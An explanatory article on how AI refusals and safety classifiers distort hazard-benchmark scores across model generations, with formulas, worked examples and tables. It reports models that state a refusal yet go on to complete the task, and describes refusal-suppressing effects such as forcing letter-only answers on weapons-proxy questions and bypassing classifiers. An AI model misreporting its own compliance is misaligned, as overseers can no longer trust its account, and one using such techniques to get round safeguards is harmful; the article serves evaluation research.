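# Refusal training as a confound when hazard scores are compared across AI model generations

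## What is being compared, and why does refusal matter?

A hazard benchmark tests how well an AI model handles knowledge or tasks relevant to causing serious harm, usually with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The model's result is its hazard score. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these benchmarks on successive releases and use the scores to judge what each model could help a malicious user do. Researchers also compare hazard scores with a general capability score, a single number that summarises a model's results on many ordinary benchmarks, to find out whether the hazard benchmark measures anything beyond general capability.

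Refusals complicate that comparison. Developers train their models to decline certain requests (refusal training), and some also run separate software that blocks suspicious requests. These safeguards change from release to release, so a hazard score can fall, rise or diverge from general capability while the model's underlying ability stays the same. Refusal is then a confound, a third factor that changes a measured relation and whose effect an analyst can mistake for the thing under study.

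### The benchmarks

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Of the three public benchmarks that appeared most often, two deal directly with hazard. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose 2024 conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge to avoid publishing the dangerous material itself.

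The other is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. Its 322 questions, often with images, cover practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own sub-areas. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP, whose questions often strike them as science-quiz material.

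In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026, SecureBio describes three further tests of its own:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a few pathogens that experts picked out as especially open to misuse.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs.
- World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions, with free-form answers, on knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold.

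In agentic tasks, by contrast, the model works through a long job with software tools. SecureBio has several such tasks in computational biology. In cybersecurity, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the model has to find its own way into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model less than five months older, never did. In comparisons across generations like this one, two releases of one developer's model take the same test, and someone has to interpret the difference in their results.

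The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a common measure of general capability. SecureBio now publishes its scores for more than three years of models on a dashboard, and combines them into a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch's. Anyone can compare the two indices.

### Does a hazard benchmark measure anything of its own?

A model that reads, remembers and reasons better will do better on almost any exam, including one in virology, so a rising VCT score is weak evidence that the model has improved at virology in particular. If evaluators could predict hazard scores from a model's general capability score, a costly hazard test would add little. A hazard score that departs from the prediction is more informative, because the model may be unusually strong in one dangerous field, or its developer may have removed dangerous knowledge from it.

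Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of people. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed two requirements for a test. It should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity), and it should agree less with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). A test of social skill that ranked people exactly as an intelligence test does would fail the second requirement, even if its questions looked sensible. Campbell and Fiske also proposed measuring each trait with the same set of methods, because two tests can agree just by sharing a method.

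In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these requirements to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so much of what it measures may be reasoning. In one subset, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as grader predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. Refusal can plausibly have a similar effect on hazard tests, making two tests that both provoke refusals agree partly because the same cautious models do badly on both.

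A single benchmark can seem to track general capability or not, depending on which score the analyst uses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each record safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, scores on a general knowledge exam correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the safe and the unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records correctly labeled safe. Both correlations come from the same answers, though 20 models allow only rough estimates.

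For hazard benchmarks, discriminant analysis means testing whether hazard scores carry information that general capability does not, usually by correlating the two across many models. (Statisticians use the same name for an unrelated classification method.) The analyst looks for a dissociation, a pattern in which hazard scores and general capability don't rise and fall together. Li and colleagues deliberately produced one by altering a model's internal activity on hazardous text, which cut its WMDP scores sharply and mostly preserved its results on general tests. The dissociation is real if the model lost the knowledge, but a model that kept all its knowledge and declined to answer the WMDP questions would get the same scores.

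### Ability, willingness and blocking

To answer a hazard benchmark question correctly, a model must be able to work out the answer (ability) and be disposed to give it (willingness), and no outside system can block the request or the answer. Refusal training acts on willingness, but a single percentage score combines the effects of all three.

Classifiers are separate systems that screen requests or answers and can block them or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor both requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of potentially harmful information. Systems that send flagged requests elsewhere usually use a fallback, in which a different and generally weaker model takes over. This complicates measurement because the tester may receive an ordinary-looking answer, and part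 of the score then reflects the other model's performance.

A tester who sees only that no answer came back may be unable to tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it. SecureBio therefore logs the two separately on ABC-Bench, one of its agentic benchmarks, as "content filter" and "model refusal". The proportion of each differs greatly between products. Wintermute et al. (2026) gave biology tasks, some legitimate and some with a concealed hazard, to 16 combinations of model and agent software. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had begun to reason about the task. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gives one breakdown, from a version of the test in which the model judges whether it should accept each task. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, 60% of the legitimate tasks were refused, and the filter caused two-thirds of those refusals.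 With xAI's Grok 4.6, LatchBio found that nearly all refusals came from the model itself.

Evaluators can remove some of these layers. The production model is the version users receive, with all its safeguards. An elicited variant is any version that the developer or tester has altered or configured so that safeguards do not hide its ability. The most thorough kind is the helpful-only variant, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls a model "railfree" if it has neither outside filters nor learned refusals. Switching off only the classifiers ends their blocking but leaves the model's learned refusals in place.

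The same model can produce very different results under these arrangements. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one underlying model on an agentic task about how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The helpful-only variant refused nothing and scored 69.8%. With production safeguards, external systems blocked every request, so the test showed none of the model's ability. An early variant with its biological classifiers off refused about 2% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

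### How a new generation moves the score

A generation is one release in a developer's sequence of models. A new release can change the hazard score in two ways. New data and more training change the model's ability, which affects both the hazard score and the general capability score. New refusal training, often accompanied by new classifiers, affects almost only the hazard score, because ordinary benchmarks contain little that a model would refuse. In SecureBio's check of GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. But some of Wintermute's set-ups refused up to 74% of legitimate biology tasks, so refusals could also lower a general index that includes a lot of biology. An analyst who has only the two final scores cannot tell whether a change came from ability or from refusals.

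Safeguards differ enough between models to affect comparisons of hazard scores. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models on prompts that a model should refuse from the general public, and their refusal rates span more than 90 percentage points.

The two paths also affect each other, because developers tend to tighten safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic first turned on its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, after rising evaluation results meant that the company could no longer confidently rule out serious help to would-be weapon makers. SecureBio later found that Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT questions but scored higher on those it answered than the GPT-5.5 version tested in 2026. The few questions it answered may have been easier than the rest, so this does not prove that Opus 4 knew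 more, but it shows how counting refusals as wrong answers could place a very capable model near the bottom. If the most capable models also refuse the most, adding more models to the sample will not average out the distortion.

GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, show how much a hazard score can differ from a model's ability. On the DNA-screening task, the helpful-only variants scored 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a slight decline. With classifiers off, the older model refused everything, while the first version of the newer one refused almost nothing. An evaluator who had only those two versions and counted refusals as failures would probably have reported a large increase in dangerous ability.

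Such a leap would be a false dissociation, in which hazard scores and general capability move apart because refusal changed. Looser refusals make a model seem to have gained a special ability to cause harm, and stricter ones make it seem to have lost dangerous knowledge it still has.

The opposite error is to miss a real dissociation because changes in refusal hide it. Suppose that a new model has improved at virology much more than its general progress would predict, but its developer has also made it more cautious. The extra refusals can lower its hazard score to about what its general capability score would predict, leading an analyst to conclude that the virology test measures nothing beyond general capability. Or suppose that a developer removes hazardous knowledge from a model and relaxes its refusals in the same release. The model now attempts questions that its predecessor declined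 and gets some of them right, so its score holds steady despite the lost knowledge. This error is harder to catch than the first because analysts see no reason to investigate a hazard score that moves in step with general capability.

### Cannot or will not

People who use these benchmarks tend to trust low scores more than high ones. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not establish danger, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a plan. Ho and Berg read biological benchmarks the same way, treating poor results as a good sign and strong results as highly ambiguous. The reassurance therefore rests on low scores, which a model can also get by refusing tasks it is able to do.

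Which of the two is true matters little to someone asking what an ordinary user can get from the product today, but it matters a great deal when a developer decides which safeguards a model needs. If the evidence that a model does not need strong protection came from a model that was already refusing, the developer would be justifying the removal of safeguards with a result those safeguards helped produce.

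Safeguards can also fail. Li and colleagues note that carefully built prompts get around refusal training, and SecureBio warns that classifiers can be bypassed, or that a provider may disable them for trusted customers. Users then have access to any abilities the safeguards were blocking. For this reason, Anthropic gave participants in a controlled trial on planning a hypothetical bioweapon a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, to see the most that the model could contribute. However, AISI, which disabled the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy runs, states that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment.

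## How does a refusal change a hazard score?

When a model refuses a benchmark question, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have answered. Some evaluators count the refusal as a wrong answer, which gives a zero-scored result. Others score only the questions the model answered, which gives a refusal-corrected result. Despite its name, a refusal-corrected result can also be wrong, either too high or too low.

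### The two rules in symbols

For each question on a benchmark, let p be the chance that the model gets it right if it answers, and r the chance that it refuses. A model may refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next, so evaluators usually ask each question several times. The true score T is the average of p over all the questions, which is the score the model would get if it never refused.

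To earn a point under zero scoring, the model has to answer (chance 1 − r) and then be right (chance p). If its refusal on a given run has nothing to do with whether it would have been right on that run, the expected zero-scored result Z is:

Z = average of (1 − r)p = T − average of rp

The average of rp cannot be negative, so zero scoring never overstates ability on average. The amount by which it understates ability depends on both p and r. A refusal lowers the score by a full point on a question the model would certainly have got right, but has no effect on one it would have got wrong. The more capable of two models with the same refusal rate therefore usually loses more points.

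For the refusal-corrected result C, the evaluator takes the same points and divides them by the share of questions answered. If R is the average refusal rate:

C = average of (1 − r)p, divided by (1 − R)

The average of rp equals RT plus the covariance of r and p, written Cov(r, p). The covariance is positive if the model tends to refuse questions it would have got right, and negative if it tends to refuse those it would have got wrong. Substituting this into the formula gives:

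C = T − Cov(r, p) / (1 − R)

C is therefore unbiased only if refusal is unrelated to the chance of success, which is a weaker condition than random refusal. A model could refuse every question on one topic and C would still be right if the model would have done about as well on that topic as on the others. C is too high if the model refuses mainly hard questions and too low if it refuses mainly easy ones.

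Dividing by 1 − R magnifies the error in C when the refusal rate is high. A covariance of −0.02 inflates C by about 3 percentage points when the model refuses 35% of the questions, and by 20 points when it refuses 90%. Chance errors grow too, because fewer answers remain to average.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Sixty are sensitive, and the model would get 40% of them right. The other 40 are mild, and it would get 70% right. The true score is (24 + 28) / 100 = 52%.

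Now suppose the model refuses 80% of the sensitive questions and none of the mild ones. It answers 12 sensitive questions, getting 4.8 right on average, and all 40 mild ones, getting 28 right. The zero-scored result divides these 32.8 points by 100 and comes to 32.8%, while the refusal-corrected result divides them by the 52 questions answered and comes to 63.1%. Neither is close to 52%. In the formula, the covariance is −0.0576, and dividing it by 0.52, the share of questions answered, accounts for the 11 extra points in the refusal-corrected result.

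Other patterns of refusal give other results for the same model:

| What the model refuses | Questions refused | Zero-scored | Refusal-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 80% of the sensitive questions | 48 | 32.8% | 63.1% |
| 48% of all questions, at random | 48 | 27.0% | 52.0% |
| 80% of the mild questions | 32 | 29.6% | 43.5% |

If an older release had the same knowledge and refused nothing, it would score 52% under both rules. An evaluator comparing it with the release that refuses sensitive questions would report a 19-point drop under zero scoring and an 11-point gain after refusal correction, although ability had not changed.

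### Why evaluators choose one rule or the other

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese licensing exams for the medical professions, counts every non-answer as wrong. This scores all models on the same number of questions, so none can raise its score by declining the difficult ones. When a model does decline difficult questions, the covariance is negative and refusal correction overstates the model's ability.

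LatchBio leaves refusals out of the main score on its biology benchmark. It argues that a model can demonstrate capability only on questions it attempts, so counting refusals as failures would penalise the model for its safeguards. That is a good reason to distrust scores that count refusals as failures as a measure of ability, but the questions a model answers may still not be representative of the ones it refuses.

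Whether the questions a model answers are representative of the whole test varies from test to test. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports two results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on ordinary medical benchmarks: a zero-scored result, which counts refusals as wrong, and a refusal-corrected result, which excludes them. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions on MedQA, a test modeled on the US medical licensing exam. Its zero-scored result was 79.7%, the lowest of four models, and its refusal-corrected result was 96.6%, the highest. It also moved from last to first on PubMedQA, a test of reading biomedical abstracts, where the two results were 65.0% and 81.3%. The other three models refused almost nothing on either test.

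The corrected MedQA figure is probably close to the truth. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 222 of them by refusing. All three other models got 215 of those 258 right, so comparable models could easily answer most of the refused questions. The refusals depended on topic, since 92% of them were on the part of the exam that covers basic science, compared with 45% of the answered questions. There is little sign that they depended on difficulty.

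The three tasks of ABC-Bench show the opposite pattern. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, found the most refusals on the DNA-screening task, which was also the hardest. The four models that answered it freely all did worse on it than on a task about designing DNA fragments that fit together. Averaging the three tasks after dropping refusals would therefore overrate the models that refused the hardest one. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at DNA screening and averaged 0.95 out of 1 on the other two tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted all three and averaged 0.91, but it averaged 0.97 on the two that Opus 4.6 attempted. *ABC-Bench* avoids this problem by reporting each task separately.

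Reporting refusals separately from scores does not help if a model refuses selectively within a task. On fragment design, Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing and scored 0.96, while the later Sonnet 4.6 refused half of its attempts and scored 0.70 on the others. On the third task, programming a laboratory robot, neither model refused anything, and the score rose from 0.51 for Sonnet 4 to 1.00 for Sonnet 4.6. It would be odd for a model that had otherwise improved so much to get worse at fragment design, though it is possible.

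### When almost nothing is left to score

A toxin-design benchmark clearly shows how counting refusals as zero can affect comparisons between one developer's models. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 models 631 prompts that asked for toxin-like proteins. Their score is the share of all prompts on which the output passed computer checks for biological plausibility and predicted toxicity, so a refusal counts as zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25.2%, GPT-5 scored 0.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 24.1%. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that the ability nearly disappeared in GPT-5 and returned in GPT-5.2.

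The trend across models looks different once refusals are excluded. GPT-4o refused 0.3% of the prompts, GPT-5 refused 97.5% and GPT-5.2 refused 42.3%. Dividing each score by the share of prompts answered gives about 25% for GPT-4o, 12% for GPT-5 and 42% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 look equal when refusals count as zero, but after this adjustment they differ by about 17 percentage points. The GPT-5 figure is very unreliable because it rests on about two successes in 16 answers.

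Okonkwo's team got even less usable data from RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and one more reply was unreadable. Okonkwo and colleagues report that it named the right disease first 0.36% of the time, and they describe this figure as based on the six remaining answers. That is impossible, because even one success in six would be 17%. The figure matches four successes out of all 1,122 cases, which is a zero-scored result. The refusal-corrected score would be four out of six, or 67%. The other three models scored between 21% and 28%, so Fable 5 did far worse than they did under one rule and more than twice as well under the other. Six answers are too few to show which score better reflects its ability.

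If a model refuses everything, its zero-scored result is 0% and its refusal-corrected result is undefined, because it would require dividing zero by zero. This happened on the DNA-screening task with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and later with the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also tested the helpful-only variant of GPT-5.6 Sol, which set a new record on the same task.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

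SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 show how the choice of rule affects a comparison between generations. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions of the unfinished model) from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the external filters for biological content switched off. It ran the newer checkpoint at a very high reasoning setting on its four question-and-answer benchmarks. The checkpoint reached the 100th percentile of human experts on all four, and it refused very little:

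| Benchmark | Checkpoint's score | Refused by the checkpoint | Models that scored higher on what they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 52.0% | None | None |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| HPCT (high-concern pathogens) | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| WCB (rare specialist knowledge) | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

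On HPCT, the two scoring rules lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI's models got better or worse. If refusals score zero, a model's score cannot exceed the share of questions it answers, so GPT-5.4 could have scored at most 65%, and only by getting every answer right. In practice it would have scored well below the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's 64.7%, and the new model would look like a large advance in dangerous knowledge. After refusal correction, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, so the new model looks slightly worse or unchanged.

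The correct reading depends on how GPT-5.4 would have done on the 35% of questions it refused. Suppose, for illustration, that it scored 70% on the questions it answered. It would then have needed about 55% on the refused questions to match the checkpoint overall. That is plausible, but so are much higher and lower scores. The uncertainty is much greater for Opus 4, because its score covers less than a tenth of the test.

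WCB has lower refusal rates, but the scores are also closer together. GPT-5.2 beat the checkpoint by 3 points on the questions it answered. If the checkpoint's true score is 53.2%, GPT-5.2 would lose that lead on the full test by getting fewer than about 37% of its refused questions right. If refusals are scored as zero, the order changes to GPT-5.2 Pro (about 53%), the checkpoint (about 51%), GPT-5.4 (about 48%) and GPT-5.2 (about 47%). That may be why SecureBio's text calls the checkpoint second-highest on WCB while naming three models that did better after refusal correction.

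In its charts for MBCT, HPCT and WCB, SecureBio fades the data points of models that refused more than 25% of the questions, and on HPCT it adds a warning sign to those that refused more than 90%. The ABC-Bench paper marks refusal rates of at least 50% with one asterisk, at least 90% with two, and 100% with a dagger. Its results table omits the scores of models that refused 90% or more. These marks stop readers from taking the least reliable scores at face value, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for how close the scores are. GPT-5.2 refused 16% of the WCB questions, which is below SecureBio's 25% threshold, but refusals on that scale could easily explain a 3-point lead.

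On BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer of the high-risk prompts than GPT-5.4 had. SecureBio draws no conclusion about the finished product from this result, because the GPT-5.4 figure included refusals by classifiers and the GPT-5.5 tests ran without them.

### Refusals that still earn credit

Both formulas assume that a refusal contains no answer. That assumption did not hold for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on SecureBio's agentic tests, which include ABLE, a series of nine tasks that follow the steps of designing a protein with specialised AI tools. The checkpoint often declined the task and proposed a safer alternative, then proceeded with the alternative in a way that would also have satisfied the original request. In some runs of one task, it stated a refusal but kept using its tools and completed part or all of the work.

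A run that includes a refusal can still earn credit. On several ABLE tasks, the checkpoint's overall score exceeded the share of runs it did not refuse, which would be impossible if every refused run scored zero. On the planning task, the checkpoint stated a refusal in every run and still earned credit. On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint partly or wholly refused 23% of its DNA-screening attempts, but in most of those it still submitted a partially correct answer.

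The formula for the zero-scored result needs one more term to cover such cases. Let q be the average credit that a refused attempt at a question earns. The raw score, with all earned credit left in, is:

Raw score = average of (1 − r)p + rq

When q is zero, this equals the zero-scored result. In the 100-question example, if each refused sensitive question earns half of what a willing answer would, or 20% on average, the 48 refusals add 9.6 points and the raw score is 42.4%. The model now has three results (32.8%, 42.4% and 63.1%), and none of them matches its true score of 52%.

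For ABC-Bench, SecureBio charts one score that counts refused attempts as zero and another that leaves them out. On ABLE, its refusal-corrected accuracy excludes every run with a refusal statement, even if the model went on to help. This rule is consistent, but it discards some of the evidence that matters most for safety. Every run on the planning task contained a refusal statement, so the refusal-corrected result was undefined even though the model had given useful answers. SecureBio found that the checkpoint's ABLE performance after correction was on par with other leading models, but said the number of refusals made it difficult to draw firm conclusions.

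Cybersecurity scores can overlap with refusals for another reason. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and BOTS v1, a set of exercises in investigating attacks. On Cybench, it counts a run as a refusal only if the run also failed. On BOTS v1, it flags a refusal anywhere in the transcript, so a run in which the agent refuses once and later succeeds counts toward both the refusal rate and the points. The two refusal rates therefore measure different things, and subtracting refused runs from a BOTS v1 score would remove some real successes.

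### How evaluators detect refusals

An evaluator has to identify refusals before applying either the zero-scored or the refusal-corrected rule. The simplest evidence is a status code from the provider showing that a filter or refusal ended the reply. Okonkwo's team combined these codes with a list of typical refusal phrases. On one benchmark, 266 of 305 refused replies came back empty. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the provider had blocked, and a judge who saw only the text might have called them answers. A refused request that goes to a fallback may leave no visible refusal.

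Lists of refusal phrases are easy to use but misclassify some replies, because a model can apologise and then help, or withhold the substance without apologising. Many evaluators therefore have another language model read the replies. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) first check the status code, then put every non-empty reply to a jury of three models, which decides by majority. The jurors agreed on about 96% of the replies. A reply with neither text nor readable reasoning counts as a refusal, so some technical failures could be counted as refusals.

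Even a reliable judge needs a rule for partial answers, and SecureBio's benchmarks use conflicting rules. BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues, counts a reply that gives some of the requested substance as an answer, even if it is incomplete and full of warnings. ABC-Bench counts a partial answer as a refusal if it cites safety concerns, so the two benchmarks could classify the same reply differently.

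Evaluators also disagree about replies that decline the request and offer general background instead. BioTIER counts these replies as refusals, as does *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the benchmark to a newer model. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite view. It found that a standard judge was flagging refusals followed by general information about the harmful topic, treated these as false alarms and rewrote the judge's instructions so that it would no longer flag them. Either rule can suit its purpose, but refusal rates are not comparable between studies that use different rules.

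Judges also make plain mistakes. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of what models know about different cultures, used refusal phrases and a small language model to label refusals. Three people reviewed 500 of the replies labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. A wider check of nearly 219,000 such replies from 26 models flagged 36.5% as probably not refusals. The study's main finding held after relabelling, so a high error rate need not overturn a conclusion. Quan's team estimated that their judge's mistakes could change a model's score by at most 1.5 percentage points.

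If the refusal detector misses a refusal, it counts as a wrong answer and pulls the refusal-corrected result down towards the zero-scored one. In the 100-question example, a detector that missed half of the 48 refusals would give 43.2% instead of 63.1%, and one that missed 11 would give the correct 52% by accident. If the detector mistakes answers for refusals, the result rises when those answers were mostly wrong and falls when they were mostly right. A newer release that hedges more could therefore appear to have gained or lost ability just because the detector classifies its style differently.

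Some detectors also affect the test while it is running. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the first detected refusal normally ends the run, and the agent is scored on what it has produced so far. If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary remark as a refusal, the run ends early, and rescoring it later cannot recover the work the agent would have done.

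## Why do some hazard tests trigger refusals and others not?

A model can refuse most of one hazard test and answer nearly all of another on the same subject. Part of the difference comes from the form of the answer, which may be a single letter, free text or a long task using software tools. The rest comes from what the test requires the model to produce. A comparison across generations can therefore go wrong just because the evaluators changed tests.

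### The same questions with and without options

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared the original multiple-choice WMDP questions with open-ended versions made by deleting the answer options. A little under a quarter of the questions needed rewording, since "Which of the following" makes no sense without a list. They tested both versions on two small models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

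In the open-ended version, the team ran each question ten times on Llama and eight times on Qwen, and searched the replies for refusal phrases. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. The team then grouped the questions by how often each model had refused them. In the multiple-choice version, the team told the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. They recorded the most probable first token (a word or piece of a word) and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

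The models refused almost no multiple-choice questions, even those that Llama had refused in more than half of its open-ended runs. Accuracy was about the same whether a model had refused the open-ended version often, rarely or never, and the correlation between refusals and correct answers was not statistically significant. The models could therefore pick out answers to many questions that they declined to answer in free text.

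Refusal correction gives an unbiased score when refusal is unrelated to the chance of answering correctly. The flat accuracy means this condition roughly held here, if multiple-choice accuracy is a fair guide to how the models would have done in free text. It may not hold elsewhere, as the refusals on ABC-Bench's hardest task showed.

### What the letter instruction does

Epifantsev's team tested which part of the multiple-choice prompt reduced refusals, using 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of Llama's open-ended refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. This probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options, and between 0.34 and 0.52 when an added sentence described the item as multiple choice. Adding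 an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings gave similar results.

Answer options alone therefore do little to prevent refusals. Two teams could both report a multiple-choice WMDP score but get different refusal rates if one accepts only a letter and the other lets the model write an explanation first.

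A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The team also used a technique called the tuned lens to estimate which token each model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When the questions were multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped within a few middle layers, and the refusal signal stayed near zero throughout. When the questions were open-ended, Llama's refusal signal built up gradually over many layers.

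A second measurement used the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, similarity to this pattern was about 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and about 0.035 in multiple choice, where the prompt asked for a letter. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, so by this measure the multiple-choice versions were almost indistinguishable from harmless prompts.

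To test whether choosing a letter causes the refusal to disappear, which neither measurement shows, the team disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letter in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, while the refusal signal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. This is evidence of a causal link, but 0.05 is far below the 0.5 seen without the letter instruction, so these heads explain only a small part of the effect. In Qwen, disabling the equivalent heads did not bring refusals back.

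Both models are very small by current standards, and they ran without extended reasoning or classifiers. A model that reasons at length before choosing a letter has more opportunity to refuse. A classifier screens the question separately, so telling the model to answer with a letter may not affect it. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused many questions on MedQA, a multiple-choice exam.

Tests with the same format can also have different refusal rates because of their subject matter. SecureBio modelled both MBCT and HPCT on VCT, but Claude Opus 4 refused a larger share of the questions on HPCT, which covers high-concern pathogens, than on MBCT.

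### Format effects without refusals

Format can change a score even when refusal plays no part. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 percentage points higher on the social bias test BBQ, 5.7 points higher on a test of common misconceptions, and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The claim that format shifts safety scores by 5 to 20 points comes from these results.

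None of these was a hazard test, and Gringras says the effect on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge is still unknown. The gaps also combine the effects of format and grader, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones.

Gringras included MMLU, a general knowledge exam, as a control. Models scored 85.4% on it in multiple choice and 76.2% in open form. A hazard score could plausibly fall by a similar amount after the same change of format, even if the models refused nothing.

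### Agentic tasks in biology

Free text and tool use give a model more opportunity to refuse. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint, for example, refused on ABC-Bench's DNA-screening task but not on VCT. Liu and colleagues wrote the DNA-screening prompt to conceal its purpose, but several models still refused every attempt. But agentic tasks do not always trigger refusals. Only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts at the same benchmark's laboratory robot task.

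Agentic tasks can also end in refusal when the answer format is short and fixed. Wintermute's benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), has 61 routine tasks and 46 with a concealed hazard, and presents them in two ways. In one, the agent receives only the task, and in the other, it must return "accept" or "refuse" with reasons from a fixed list. Even in the second, many of the legitimate tasks given to GPT-5.5 ended in refusal, mostly because of the provider's filter. Unlike WMDP's instruction to answer with a letter, this format permits refusal, and a filter can block a request whatever the answer format.

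### The same software flaw at three stages

Cybersecurity allows a cleaner comparison because evaluators can change the request while keeping the underlying problem the same. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) has 430 tasks built around known software vulnerabilities, each divided into three stages. The agent must first find and explain a flaw, then show that someone can trigger it, then turn it into a working attack. Each stage starts afresh, so a refusal at one does not carry over to the next.

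Five of the seven closed models refused every request at the second and third stages. Refusal rates varied widely at the first stage, where GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the same vulnerabilities would therefore give a usable score if only the first stage were used, but zero if only the third were. All three stages are agentic, so agentic format alone cannot explain the difference.

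The cause also differs from the one Epifantsev's team found. Provider filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals in *CyberDualEval*, so the differences between stages mostly reflect what the filters screened for. Long tasks give such filters many chances to intervene. Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a filter stopped it. In 12 refused runs, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working result.

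### Attack and defence

*Beyond Success Rate* shows how refusals can affect a comparison of models. It used the same basic agent for Cybench's hacking challenges and BOTS v1's investigations, changing only the tools. On Cybench, every refused run scored zero.

| Model | Cybench runs refused | Cybench score | BOTS v1 runs with a refusal | BOTS v1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 117 | 94.1% | 0 of 93 | 81.0% |
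| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 0 of 93 | 91.4% |
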